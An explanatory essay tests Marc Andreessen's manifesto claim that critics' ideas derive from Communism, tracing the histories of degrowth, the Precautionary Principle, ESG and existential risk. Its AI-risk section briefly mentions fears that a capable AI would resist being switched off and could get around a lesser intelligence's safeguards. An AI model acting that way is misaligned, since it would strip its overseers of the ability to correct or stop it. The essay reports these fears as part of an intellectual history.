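# Marc Andreessen's claim that technology's critics spread "zombie ideas" derived from Communism

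## What the manifesto says about its enemies

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen on 16 October 2023, defends technology, economic growth and free markets. In a section near the end headed "The Enemy", Andreessen writes that society has suffered a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology, based on "zombie ideas, many derived from Communism". A zombie idea is one that survives although experience has refuted it. He lists sustainability, tech ethics and existential risk among the campaign's names. People who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction call that danger an existential risk, so the passage also covers AI safety, the research and policy work that tries to keep AI systems from causing serious harm.

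Marc Andreessen co-created Mosaic, an early web browser, and co-founded Netscape, which AOL later bought for $4.2 billion, according to *Marc Andreessen*, the biography on his firm's website. He and Ben Horowitz founded that firm, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), in 2009. President Trump named new members of his science and technology advisory council in March 2026 (Fortune, 2026). The American Institute of Physics (AIP) published a list of them, which includes Andreessen and only one university scientist. On 1 January 2026, a16z reposted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a podcast episode in which the two partners answer listeners' questions about the manifesto.

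The manifesto reads more like a creed than an article. Jones (2023), in *Marc Andreessen just dropped a ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’*, counted 5,200 words in 15 parts, with line breaks like a poem's and the phrase "We believe" 113 times. It has no footnotes. Andreessen closes instead, "In lieu of detailed endnotes and citations", with a list of 56 "patron saints" whose work he tells the reader to read. They include the economists Friedrich Hayek and Thomas Sowell, some pseudonymous social media accounts, and John Galt, a character in a novel. The lack of citations hardly matters for most of the essay, which states beliefs, but it matters a good deal for a claim about where ideas came from, because the list doesn't show which idea descends from which Communist.

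Andreessen published an essay called "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023. Fortune (2023) described the manifesto, which followed in October, as a sequel that took the same themes further.

### The twelve names

Andreessen begins "The Enemy" by stating that the enemies are "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He then describes what he calls a campaign "against technology and against life" and gives it twelve names, most of them ordinary terms from business, environmental policy or the technology industry.

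| Name in the manifesto | What people usually mean by it |
|---|---|
| existential risk | a risk of human extinction, or of permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future |
| sustainability | meeting present needs without using up what later generations will need |
| ESG | environmental, social and governance standards that investors apply to companies |
| Sustainable Development Goals | seventeen goals for 2030 that the member states of the United Nations adopted in 2015 |
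| social responsibility | the view that companies owe society more than profits and obedience to the law |
| stakeholder capitalism | running companies for workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders |
| Precautionary Principle | the rule that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off preventing serious harm; stronger versions demand proof of safety first |
| trust and safety | the work of online companies against fraud, abuse and harmful content on their services |
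| tech ethics | the study and practice of judging how technology ought to be designed and used |
| risk management | spotting possible losses in advance and limiting them, as banks and engineers do |
| de-growth | the proposal that rich countries deliberately shrink production and consumption |
| the limits of growth | the thesis that a finite planet cannot support endless growth; the phrase echoes *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome |

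Andreessen writes that the campaign is based on bad ideas of the past, which he calls "zombie ideas, many derived from Communism, disastrous then and now". He does not say which ideas these are.

He then names his enemies in sentences that begin "Our enemy is". They include stagnation, "statism, authoritarianism, collectivism, central planning, socialism", bureaucracy, monopolies, cartels and speech control. He gives the Precautionary Principle its own paragraph. Jones noticed that regulation comes up only once, in the phrase "regulatory capture", which means that an industry gains control of the officials who oversee it. The final enemy is the philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche's Last Man, who wants comfort and safety and doesn't aspire to anything greater.

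The manifesto lists its enemies as bad ideas, but it also describes many people. Andreessen calls the "credentialed expert worldview" "delusional, unelected, and unaccountable", though "unelected" applies to people rather than ideas. He writes that the wish for fewer people and less energy is "trendy among our elites". He also says techno-optimists will explain to the people "captured by these zombie ideas" that their fears are unwarranted. He believes these people suffer from *ressentiment*, the French word for resentment. Philosophers since Nietzsche have used the French word in a narrower sense, for the grudge of people who feel powerless and come to condemn as evil whatever they cannot have. Andreessen describes it as "a witches' brew of resentment, bitterness, and rage" that leads its sufferers to hold mistaken values.

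In the manifesto's account, people who believe in sustainability are not quite reasoning, though they are not wicked. Even if this explains why they hold their view, it does not show that the view is false.

Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared the manifesto with texts from two AI research organisations, one that warns of extinction and one that stresses the harm AI already does. They concluded that Andreessen recasts worries about inequality, ethics and precaution "as ideological or irrational". This fits the passage well, since it makes such worries seem ideological by tracing them to Communism and irrational by attributing them to *ressentiment*. They also write that he often dismisses critics as "Luddites" or "communists". This slightly overstates the case, because "Luddites" occurs only once in the manifesto and Andreessen never calls any named person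 a Communist.

### Where else Communism appears

Andreessen and Horowitz discussed "Oppenheimer & the Catastrophe of Communism" in August 2023, two months before the manifesto, according to a16z's episode list. Some form of the word "Communism" appears four times in the manifesto, the last time in the sentence on zombie ideas.

The earliest mention of Communists is in a passage on markets and innovation. Andreessen writes that their upward spiral has continued for centuries "despite continuous howling from Communists and Luddites". The Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s, a generation before Marx and Engels published *The Communist Manifesto* in 1848. So by Andreessen's own account, hostility to technology has at least one source that is not Communist and is much older than six decades.

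Andreessen writes that anyone who wants to see environmental devastation should visit a former Communist country, and "Google the Aral Sea". The Aral Sea was a vast salt lake in Central Asia, most of which dried up after Soviet planners began diverting its rivers in the 1960s to irrigate cotton. The example is good evidence that central planning can ruin nature, but it is awkward for the passage on enemies. The planners pursued output through large-scale engineering, with very little precaution. If that is how Communism treated nature, sustainability looks more like an objection to what Communists did than an idea inherited from them.

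The manifesto's remaining mention of Communism draws on Thomas Sowell, an American economist who divides political thinkers by their view of human nature. Those with a "Constrained Vision" think people are permanently flawed and trust trade-offs, incentives and time-tested institutions, while those with an "Unconstrained Vision" think reason and good intentions can remake society. Andreessen says techno-optimists hold the Constrained Vision and contrasts it with the "Unconstrained Vision of Utopia, Communism, and Expertise", treating Communism and the authority of experts as forms of one outlook. This is the closest he comes to explaining how a campaign by ethicists, fund managers and safety researchers might be connected to Communism.

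The argument against central planning, in the manifesto's part on markets, could fill the gap. Andreessen takes it from Hayek. The facts needed to run an economy, such as what each customer wants and what each workshop could make at what cost, are scattered among millions of people. No office can collect them all, and they would change while it tried. Prices make this unnecessary, because a rising price draws sellers towards a shortage even when none of them knows its cause. Andreessen concludes that the centre "knows nothing" and that "centralization will starve you to death". If the fatal error of Soviet planning was the confidence that a few people at the centre could know enough to steer everyone else, the same error could occur in institutions that aren't Communist, such as a regulator's office or a company's ethics board.

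Andreessen does not extend this criticism to every public programme. He objects more to central control than to public spending. He writes that profits and a social welfare system do not conflict, and he counts welfare, basic research and national defence among the things that markets pay for.

### Three claims in one passage

The sentences about the campaign come quickly, and it is easy to accept or reject them as a block. They contain three separate claims, any of which could be true without the others:

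1. The twelve names belong to a single campaign.
2. The campaign has run for six decades, so since about 1963.
3. Many of the ideas behind it derive from Communism.

Andreessen describes a single campaign but names no organiser, founding event or document. He writes that society "has been subjected" to it, and the passive voice leaves out who is responsible. If he means a campaign in the strict sense, the claim needs evidence of coordination, such as shared leaders, money or plans. If he means only a change of mood, spread by people who may never have met, the claim is easier to believe. Even then, the twelve ideas he names should have roughly the same aim, and they do not. One of the Sustainable Development Goals is economic growth, which advocates of degrowth want rich countries to give up. Stakeholder capitalism is a proposal for how to run capitalist companies, and banks practised risk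 management to stay solvent.

The starting date of about 1963 comes from subtraction, since Andreessen mentions no event from around that year. The dates he does give concern nuclear power. In 1953 a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission called the atom a God-given instrument for constructive work. In 1973, ten years into the supposed campaign, President Nixon was still calling for 1,000 nuclear plants by the year 2000. That does not refute the date, because a campaign can take a long time to win, and Andreessen's complaint is that the plants were never built. But the claim then depends on evidence from outside the manifesto about when each of the twelve names came into use and who introduced it.

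The Communist ancestry is the hardest of the three to test, partly because Andreessen claims it only for "many" of the zombie ideas, so finding two or three without a Communist ancestor would not refute him. He also never lists the ideas. The twelve names he gives are names for the campaign that rests on them, so a defender can always reply that a critic has checked the wrong ideas. The fairest test available is to identify the idea each name stands for and count how many have a Communist past, beginning with the likeliest.

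Andreessen gives a specific origin for one name, the Precautionary Principle. He writes that it was "invented to prevent the large-scale deployment of civilian nuclear power", and does not mention Communism. The principle could still derive from Communism if its inventors were Communists who opposed reactors, but he does not say that they were.

### What "derived from" can mean

A good deal also hangs on the word "derived", which can carry a strong claim or a very weak one.

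The strong claim is that an idea descends directly from Communism, meaning that Communists held it and passed it on, through people or texts, to those who hold it now. Historians can check this by looking for citations, party memberships, letters, and links between teachers and students. The manifesto itself contains clear examples of direct descent, though not from Communism. Andreessen credits the phrase "techno-capital machine" to the philosopher Nick Land, and he openly paraphrases an older manifesto by the Italian Futurist poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, who is also on his list of patron saints. Most readers will take "derived from" to mean direct descent, which is also the sense that requires the most evidence.

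A weaker claim than derivation is that the idea and Communism share a premise. Faith in central control is the obvious candidate, given how much of the manifesto concerns Hayek. This claim could be true even if nobody who holds the idea has read Marx. To support it, a critic of the idea must show that the idea depends on the premise and would fail without it, which takes argument more than archival research. That would be a serious objection, because whatever refuted central planning would also count against the idea. But it would not show that the idea came from Communism, since both may have taken the premise from something older or arrived at it separately.

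Mere resemblance is the weakest kind of link to Communism. Thomas More's *Utopia*, which is on Andreessen's list of enemies, describes an island without private property. That looks rather Communist, but the book appeared in 1516, more than three centuries before *The Communist Manifesto*, so it cannot derive from Communism in any ordinary sense. Such resemblances are easy to find, even in proposals Andreessen supports. He writes that "Nixon was right" to propose in 1973 that the nation build 1,000 power plants by a fixed year, though that proposal sounds a good deal like a Soviet production target.

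## Whether sustainability, precaution and degrowth came from Communism

Andreessen has explained the Communist ancestry outside the manifesto, but not in his podcast episode with Horowitz about it. There the two criticise Communism at length, mostly for relying on force where markets rely on money, but they never connect it to the twelve names. Horowitz even approves of one of the names, since he thinks cryptocurrency creates "a real form of stakeholder capitalism". The closest they come to tracing the ideas' origins is a remark that most American physicists of the 1920s and 1930s became hardcore Communists. That is a large exaggeration, and physicists of that generation went on to build the atomic bomb, which makes them an unlikely source for a campaign against technology.

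He gave a fuller answer to the economics writer James Pethokoukis in *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, where he said he thinks the mentality goes back "100, 120, 140 years", to Communism and Fabianism. The Fabians were British socialists who organised in 1884 and wanted to achieve public ownership through elections and expert administration instead of revolution. Two of their leaders, Sidney and Beatrice Webb, later wrote an admiring book about the Soviet Union, so the pairing isn't absurd. But Andreessen says the mentality is at heart a belief that progress is "fundamentally evil". That is a poor description of the Fabians, who campaigned for public gas and waterworks.

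He also concedes in the interview that between 1880 and 1940 even capitalism's critics were excited about technology, and that Communists argued technological progress would finally make their system work. For his account to hold, the heirs of people who had promised abundance must have begun to condemn it at some point, probably in the 1960s.

### A left that turned against industry

Ayn Rand, the novelist who created John Galt, argued in essays collected in 1971 as *The New Left: The Anti-Industrial Revolution* that the left had reversed its case against capitalism. In her account, the old Marxists had accused capitalism of making workers poor, but when Western workers bought cars and refrigerators instead, the left accused it of producing too much and poisoning the air. If she was right, environmentalism is what remained of socialism after its predictions failed, which would make it a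 zombie idea in Andreessen's sense. Her argument explains why a disappointed Marxist might take up ecology, but it doesn't show that ecologists came to their views this way.

Herbert Marcuse comes closest to fitting her description. A German-born Marxist philosopher who taught in the United States, he published *One-Dimensional Man* in 1964, almost six decades before the manifesto. Marx had expected industrial workers to overthrow capitalism, but Marcuse thought they no longer wanted to, because consumer goods tied them to the system by satisfying needs it had created. He also denied that technology was a neutral tool that a better society could take over, since he saw domination in the way machines organised work and life. Many student radicals read him in the late 1960s.

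If part of the Marxist tradition stopped admiring technology, it is reasonable to date the change to this point. But Marcuse still hoped that automation would one day free people from most labour. Rachel Carson, a marine biologist, wrote *Silent Spring* (1962), the book about pesticides that did most to launch American environmentalism.

### Degrowth

Of the terms on Andreessen's list, degrowth has the best documented Marxist connection. André Gorz, a Marxist writer in Paris who was often at odds with the French Communist Party, used the word *décroissance* in 1972. He asked whether capitalism could survive if the earth's balance required material production to stop growing or even shrink. Historians of the movement usually credit him with first using the word in its present sense. A claim of direct descent requires this kind of evidence, which links the term to a particular Marxist writer,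 text and date.

Along with Gorz, degrowth's founders included Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen, a Romanian-born economist who had fled the country's Communist regime in 1948. He argued in 1971 that production obeys the laws of thermodynamics. It turns concentrated fuel and ore into waste heat and scattered rubbish, and no ingenuity can fully reverse this. French admirers published his essays in 1979 under the title *Demain la décroissance* ("Tomorrow, degrowth").

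The Japanese philosopher Kohei Saito argues for "degrowth communism", and his 2020 book on the subject sold about half a million copies in Japan. He reads Marx's late notebooks on soil and natural science as evidence that Marx gave up his faith in growth. Other Marxists, including the geographer Matt Huber, reject this reading. Saito's work shows that some people today combine degrowth with Communism. But degrowth was nearly fifty years old as an idea when his book appeared, and he had to argue that Marx would have approved of it because most Marxists had assumed the opposite.

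### Seven names with duller histories

Most of the other names come from officials, business schools and banks.

| Name | Date | Who introduced or popularised it | Communist link |
|---|---|---|---|
| sustainability | 1713; 1987 | a Saxon mining official writing about forestry; later a UN commission under Gro Harlem Brundtland of Norway | a few of the commissioners came from Communist states |
| social responsibility | 1953 | Howard Bowen, an American economist, in a book for a council of Protestant churches | none known |
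| risk management | 1950s | American writers on business insurance | none known |
| stakeholder capitalism | 1963; 1971 | the Stanford Research Institute; later Klaus Schwab | none known |
| the limits of growth | 1972 | researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for the Club of Rome | none known among the authors |
| ESG | 2004 | a UN office and about twenty banks and investors | none known |
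| Sustainable Development Goals | 2015 | the member states of the UN | China and Cuba approved them, as did everyone else |

Sustainability has the most plausible Communist link of the seven, because Brundtland's commission included members from the Soviet Union and China. But it also included William Ruckelshaus, who had run the US Environmental Protection Agency for Nixon and Reagan. The commission's 1987 report called for more economic growth, particularly in poor countries. Companies had their own reasons to take up the subject. *Historical Origins of Environment Sustainability in the German Chemical Industry, 1950s-1980s* (Jones and Lubinski, 2013) traces how Bayer and Henkel developed environmental strategies in response to growing evidence of pollution and the political pressure that followed.

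The Club of Rome's founders included Aurelio Peccei, a manager at the carmaker Fiat, and the Volkswagen Foundation paid for the 1972 study *The Limits to Growth*. *The Limits to Growth* used a computer model in which population, industry, food, resources and pollution affect one another, and found that growth on existing trends would hit a limit within a century. Many economists disputed the model. Its obvious intellectual ancestor is Thomas Malthus, an English clergyman whom Marx despised and who argued in 1798 that population grows faster than the food supply.

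ESG got its name from *Who Cares Wins*, a 2004 report that Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley endorsed. The report recommended attention to environmental and social issues partly because this would lead to better investments. Schwab set out his view of stakeholders in a 1971 book on managing mechanical engineering companies. That same year he founded what became the World Economic Forum, which large corporations fund. The word "stakeholder" had circulated since a 1963 memo at the Stanford Research Institute in Menlo Park, where Doug Engelbart, whom Andreessen calls a patron saint, invented the computer mouse in the same decade.

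Andreessen has a predecessor on social responsibility in Milton Friedman, another of his patron saints. Friedman wrote in 1970 that businessmen who talk about social responsibility are preaching "pure and unadulterated socialism". He reasoned that an executive who spends shareholders' money on social aims is in effect taxing them and deciding how to use the proceeds, which is a government's job. This is a serious argument about what the doctrine implies, but Friedman didn't claim that Bowen had learned it from socialists.

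### The Precautionary Principle and nuclear power

Andreessen offers a history for only one of the names, the Precautionary Principle. He told it in most detail on the Huberman Lab podcast in September 2023, a month before the manifesto. He defined the principle there as requiring inventors to prove that a technology will have no negative effects before they release it. He said the German Greens invented it in the 1970s solely to stop civilian nuclear power, by asking engineers to prove that reactors would never melt down, which no engineer can do.

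The dates don't fit an origin among the German Greens, who became a national party only in 1980. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, traces the principle, *Vorsorgeprinzip* in German, to clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s, and finds the English term from 1982. Japan's Ministry of the Environment also points to a German air-pollution law, passed in 1974, and to Swedish chemicals policy from 1969. When the West German parliament passed the 1974 law, the minister responsible for the environment was Hans-Dietrich Genscher of the pro-business Free Democrats. Eyres (2020), in *How coronavirus has led to the return of the precautionary principle*, dates the principle's formal introduction to a 1984 government report, when the conservative Helmut Kohl was chancellor and the Greens were in opposition.

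West Germany had already linked precaution to nuclear power in 1959, in a law that parliament passed to promote nuclear energy. The Atomic Energy Act required anyone who wanted to operate a reactor to take precautions (*Vorsorge*) against damage. In 1978 the country's constitutional court upheld the law under which a new type of reactor was being built at Kalkar. The judges held that nobody could demand absolute safety and that citizens had to live with some remaining risk. So German law rejected the demand for proof that Andreessen says the principle was meant to impose. The Kalkar reactor still never ran, because political opposition and rising costs ended the project.

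One source, *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (O'Riordan and Cameron, 1994), does trace the principle to "the heyday of democratic socialism in the 1930s" in Germany. The date must be wrong, since the Nazis banned the Social Democrats in 1933. Even if the principle did come from democratic socialists, they were bitter rivals of the Communists.

The principle's best-known wording is also milder than Andreessen's. Governments agreed at the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro that, where serious or irreversible damage threatens, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". This doesn't require inventors to prove anything, and the term "cost-effective" gives governments a reason to compare the harms of acting and not acting. But the version Andreessen attacks does exist. O'Riordan and Cameron list the burden of proof on "those who propose change"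 among the ideas that people attach to precaution, and they warn that such strict duties, combined with strict liability, "could throttle invention, imagination and growth".

None of this settles whether precaution held nuclear power back. A regulator can be too cautious without citing the precautionary principle, as Andreessen himself told Pethokoukis. American radiation rules, for example, assume that any dose, however small, may cause cancer, and they require operators to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable. Scientists still dispute whether the smallest doses do harm, so the rules treat uncertainty as a reason for protection. Critics argue that this sets no clear limit on how far costs can rise. Horowitz and Andreessen also argue, plausibly, that officials have an incentive to be cautious because they get little credit for a reactor that works and a great deal of blame for one that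 fails.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did not approve construction of any new reactors between 1978 and 2012. In Germany, protesters occupied a building site at Wyhl in 1975, and the plant never opened. The German government closed the country's last three reactors in April 2023, while the country still burned coal for power. Coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does, even counting Chernobyl. A regulator who worries about meltdowns and ignores smoke has been careless about the larger danger, and Andreessen seems to be right about this.

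A good part of the American retreat from nuclear power had economic causes, though. As growth in demand for electricity slowed and borrowing became expensive, utilities cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and the end of the decade, many of them before the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. France's record is hard to reconcile with blaming the Precautionary Principle itself. France built most of its reactors in the fifteen years after 1974, wrote the principle into its constitution in 2005, and still gets about two-thirds of its electricity from nuclear power. In Germany, one of the early targets of precaution was coal, since a 1983 regulation forced large power stations to remove sulphur from their smoke.

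### Communists who loved factories

Marx and Engels praised capitalism in 1848 for creating greater productive forces than all earlier generations together. They objected to who owned the factories. Lenin defined Communism in 1920 as Soviet power plus the electrification of the whole country, and in 1954 the Soviet Union connected the world's first nuclear power station to a public grid. While West Germans were camping at Wyhl to stop a nuclear plant, East Germany's Communist government was building reactors on the Baltic coast. The French Communist Party supported nuclear power too. The Soviet state also dried up the Aral Sea, an example Andreessen's manifesto itself uses, so it seems an unlikely source of excessive caution about technology in the West.

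A defender of Andreessen can answer that these ideas came from Communism through Western Marxism, the tradition of Marcuse and Gorz, which had broken with Moscow. This answer holds for about half of degrowth's intellectual sources, but it hardly applies to ESG or risk management, whose creators were not responding to Marx.

The other possible link between the twelve names and Communism is a faith in central control. O'Riordan and Cameron give this some support, calling precaution in its German form "an interventionist measure" that could justify social planning in the economy, technology and even morality. Yet they also write that the German concept includes "the fallibility of human understanding", which is very close to Hayek's premise. Hayek concluded from human ignorance that planners should leave markets alone, while the German officials concluded that industry should leave nature some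 room for error. These conclusions conflict, but neither requires a planner who knows everything.

Belief in control also appears on Andreessen's side. Farrell (2023), in *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet*, recalls that Hayek attacked the followers of Henri de Saint-Simon, a French social theorist who died in 1825, for wanting an elite to remake society on engineering principles. Farrell quotes an early journal of theirs on humanity's destiny "to exploit and modify external nature" and compares it with Andreessen's talk of overcoming nature. He grants that the Saint-Simonians glorified the state while Andreessen glorifies markets, which is a big difference. Still, the manifesto's resemblance to Saint-Simonian thought counts against it as much as a resemblance to Communism counts against a fund manager's ESG policy.

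### The Marxist roots of accelerationism

Andreessen says techno-optimists believe in accelerationism, which he defines as the deliberate propulsion of technological development. His manifesto credits Nick Land, the British philosopher most closely associated with the idea. Land's sources include *Anti-Oedipus* (1972), in which the French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari wondered whether revolutionaries should stop resisting the market and "accelerate the process" instead. Deleuze said in 1990 that both of them had remained Marxists. Marx had similarly supported free trade in an 1848 speech because he thought it would bring the revolution sooner. Land took up the idea in the 1990s but dropped the goal of revolution, welcoming capitalism's acceleration for its own sake.

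So accelerationism meets the test of direct descent about as well as degrowth does, and much better than stakeholder capitalism. Two of the patron saints, Thomas Sowell and James Burnham, were also Marxists when they were young. It is fair to reply that Land turned the idea against its source and that Sowell and Burnham changed their minds. But anyone who accepts that defence has to allow it to supporters of the twelve names too, and then a Marxist in an idea's past proves very little about the people who hold it now.

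### Whether there was a campaign

Andreessen brought up the "demoralization campaign" when Pethokoukis asked him why writing the manifesto was a good use of his time. He said that a huge number of people are trying to demoralise those who build things, and that the founders he works with feel it. He named the press, governments, think tanks, nonprofits, activists, politicians and executives of big companies, which covers most of public life, but he didn't say who directs them. His evidence is that opinions cluster, so that a person's view of nuclear power predicts their other political views. They do cluster, but political parties and social circles produce this without any plan. Andreessen also knows of exceptions, such as Stewart Brand, an environmentalist who campaigns for nuclear power and whom he praised on the Huberman Lab podcast.

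Some of the twelve names share organisers. Maurice Strong, a Canadian who made his career in oil and electricity companies, ran the UN's environmental conferences of 1972 and 1992 and sat on Brundtland's commission in between. The Sustainable Development Goals grew out of the same series of UN meetings. The organisers did coordinate, but they did so in public, and their declared aims included economic growth.

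Soviet sponsorship of these ideas would be better evidence for Andreessen's claim. Moscow did sponsor a related cause by funding the World Peace Council, which campaigned against Western nuclear weapons. But the Soviet Union had a commercial interest in nuclear power, since it was selling reactors abroad, including two to Finland that began operating around 1980.

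## AI safety, tech ethics and trust and safety in the manifesto

Andreessen puts "existential risk" first among the twelve names, but in the manifesto he offers no argument against AI risk and discusses AI only as a benefit. He calls it a "universal problem solver" and expects it to prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. He therefore argues that slowing AI down would lead to deaths, and he describes the deaths that AI could have prevented as "a form of murder". 404 Media's headline, *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”*, applies this to regulation, but his word is "deceleration", which is broader and would also cover a company that holds back a model for another month of testing.

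Axios, in *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), judged that Andreessen would have had a powerful argument if he had written only about the lives AI can save and left out his list of enemies. The strength of that argument depends on how much delaying AI would reduce the risk of human extinction, which he doesn't estimate. About 60 million people die each year. If a year's delay lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point, it would save about 80 million lives on average, more than AI could save in that year by preventing every death. If it lowered the chance by a hundredth of that, the delay could easily lead to more deaths than it prevented. His argument therefore holds only if the risk is tiny, and the manifesto supports this only with the belief that we "will always be the masters of technology".

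### The June 2023 essay

Four months before the manifesto, Andreessen (2023) had already called the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error" in *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that evolution prepared animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own and control. In his view, AI has no goals "because it's not alive", and it is no more likely to come alive than a toaster.

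The step from "not alive" to "no goals" is weak. A chess program isn't alive either, but it will give up its queen to win, and its opponent loses whether or not the program wants anything. People who worry about AI mostly fear that a very capable system will pursue the aim its makers trained into it in ways they didn't intend, and few expect it to wake up and hate us. They also fear that it will resist being switched off, because it can't achieve its aim while it is off.

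Alan Jacobs, a literary scholar who annotated Andreessen's essay, noticed that Andreessen promises every child an "infinitely compassionate" AI tutor a few pages before he compares AI to a toaster. Jacobs sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he concluded that Andreessen had called people names instead of answering the question.

Andreessen also calls the fear a moral panic, like those that greeted electric light, cars and radio. He concedes that a panic can grow out of a legitimate concern, so calling it a panic doesn't settle whether the concern is right. His better objection is that the fear is unscientific. He asks what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know danger was near. These were fair questions in 2023, and safety researchers had few good answers.

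Much of the rest concerns motives. Andreessen borrows an economists' model of reform movements, named after two groups that supported alcohol prohibition in the United States. "Baptists" sincerely believed drink was ruining society, while "Bootleggers" wanted a ban because they sold illegal liquor. In AI, he says, the Baptists are true believers in existential risk and the Bootleggers are chief executives who want regulation to keep out competitors. It is reasonable to suspect this of large companies that ask for licences. But he extends the suspicion to safety researchers and ethicists, who he says are "paid to be doomers", and he calls AI risk a cult. As evidence he quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of society is coming, and inserts AI terms in brackets.

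Andreessen does accept one danger: he thinks AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments, and his examples include bioweapons. He proposes enforcing existing laws and using AI for defence. Many people in AI safety work on this problem, so his own view implies that part of the field addresses a real danger.

### Where Marx comes in

Marx appears in the essay only in connection with jobs and inequality. Andreessen discusses the worry that the owners of AI will collect all the wealth, which he traces to Marx's claim that owners inevitably take what workers produce. He calls this a "fallacy that simply will not die" and proposes to drive a stake through its heart. He argues that owners get richer by selling a technology to the whole world, as happened with cars and mobile phones, than by keeping it to themselves.

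This looks like an early version of the "zombie ideas" sentence in the manifesto. It is also a fair use of the phrase, since Marx did hold the view and Andreessen says why he thinks events have refuted it. But he never connects Marxism to the fear of extinction, which he traces to Prometheus, Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (published in 1818, the year Marx was born) and apocalyptic religion.

A defender of Andreessen's claim could try to link AI safety to Communism through millenarianism. The historian Norman Cohn argued in *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957) that medieval apocalyptic sects anticipated the totalitarian movements of the twentieth century, including Communism. If so, AI safety and Communism might both resemble an older kind of movement, but that would not show that AI safety derives from Communism.

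### Who first worried about machine takeover

The English novelist Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines were evolving and would one day rule over people. The mathematician Alan Turing cited Butler in a 1951 lecture when he said we should expect machines to take control at some stage. I. J. Good, a statistician who had broken German codes with Turing, described in 1965 how this might happen: a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then do the same. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He thought the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

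Good's paper appeared roughly when Andreessen's six-decade campaign is supposed to have begun, but Good wanted people to build the machine, and soon.

In the 1990s the Extropians took up the idea. They were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing, and many were libertarians. Their principles included "dynamic optimism" and "spontaneous order", which they took from Hayek. Their founder, Max More, later proposed a "Proactionary Principle" to replace the precautionary principle. Members of their mailing list included Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American writer on AI.

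Bostrom's 2002 paper *Existential Risks* gave "existential risk" its current meaning, which covers both extinction and lasting damage to humanity's prospects. Its list of dangers includes nuclear war, engineered disease, a badly programmed superintelligence, and a misguided world government that permanently stops technological progress. Bostrom thus counted permanent stagnation as an existential risk twenty-one years before Andreessen called stagnation his enemy.

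In 2000 Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to speed up the arrival of superhuman AI. He soon decided that such an AI would be dangerous by default, and redirected the institute to preventing disaster. Its main early donors included Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who helped build Skype and grew up in Soviet Estonia, and Peter Thiel, a libertarian venture capitalist who has since turned against the cause. Thiel said in 2018 that "AI is communist", meaning that AI itself helps central governments watch and control people. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, later became the largest funder of AI safety.

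This history has one good link to Communism in the British physicist J. D. Bernal, who was a Communist. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929), he imagined that people would replace most of their bodies with machinery and settle space. Historians of transhumanism count him as a forerunner. But Bernal welcomed this future, and his book is closer in spirit to Andreessen's manifesto than to a warning about AI.

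Andreessen's case is stronger if "derived from" means only that AI safety shares Communism's faith in central control. Yudkowsky proposed in Time magazine in March 2023 that governments ban large AI training runs worldwide and be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Andreessen objects that a real ban would require a world government "monitoring and controlling all computers". Hayek's argument gives this objection some support, because officials would have to know which of thousands of systems were dangerous. But Andreessen is objecting to a remedy, and AI could be dangerous even if every plan to control it were bad. Researchers who test models or study how they work internally also don't need a central planner.

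### Three patron saints on catastrophe

Bertrand Russell, John von Neumann and Ray Kurzweil are all among Andreessen's patron saints, and all three wrote about technology that could destroy humanity.

Russell, the British philosopher, warned in *Icarus* (1924) that science might destroy civilisation by giving rulers more power. In 1955 he and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto on nuclear weapons, in which they asked whether humanity would "put an end to the human race" or give up war. One of its eleven signatories, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, belonged to the French Communist Party and presided over the Soviet-backed World Peace Council. Few early documents on existential risk have a clearer Communist connection. But Russell had sought signatures from both sides of the Cold War, and he had published a hostile book about Bolshevism in 1920. If Joliot-Curie's signature discredits the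 idea of existential risk, it also discredits Russell, whom Andreessen's manifesto lists among its patron saints.

Von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician and fierce anti-Communist, helped design the atomic bomb. In his essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, published in Fortune in 1955, he expected nuclear weapons and deliberate changes to the climate to strain a world of separate states, because the earth had become too small for technologies that powerful. The essay also partly supports Andreessen's position. Von Neumann thought that banning dangerous technologies wouldn't work, because their useful and harmful sides are too closely linked to separate, and he put his hope in patience, flexibility and intelligence.

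Kurzweil, an American inventor, proposed the Law of Accelerating Returns that Andreessen wants to fulfil. He is also an optimist, but he gave a long chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to the dangers of engineered viruses, self-replicating machines and hostile AI. He saw no purely technical defence against hostile AI, because a greater intelligence would get around a lesser one's safeguards. He opposed a general halt and favoured giving up only narrow, especially dangerous lines of work.

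### Tech ethics and trust and safety

Andreessen's June 2023 essay links to a post about "the original AI doomer", Norbert Wiener. Wiener was an American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In 1947 he announced that he would no longer share work that could help build guided missiles, and in 1949 he warned a trade union leader about automation. In 1960 he wrote that people should be quite sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really want. Both tech ethics and AI safety can count him as a forerunner. Soviet ideologists denounced cybernetics in the early 1950s as a reactionary pseudoscience.

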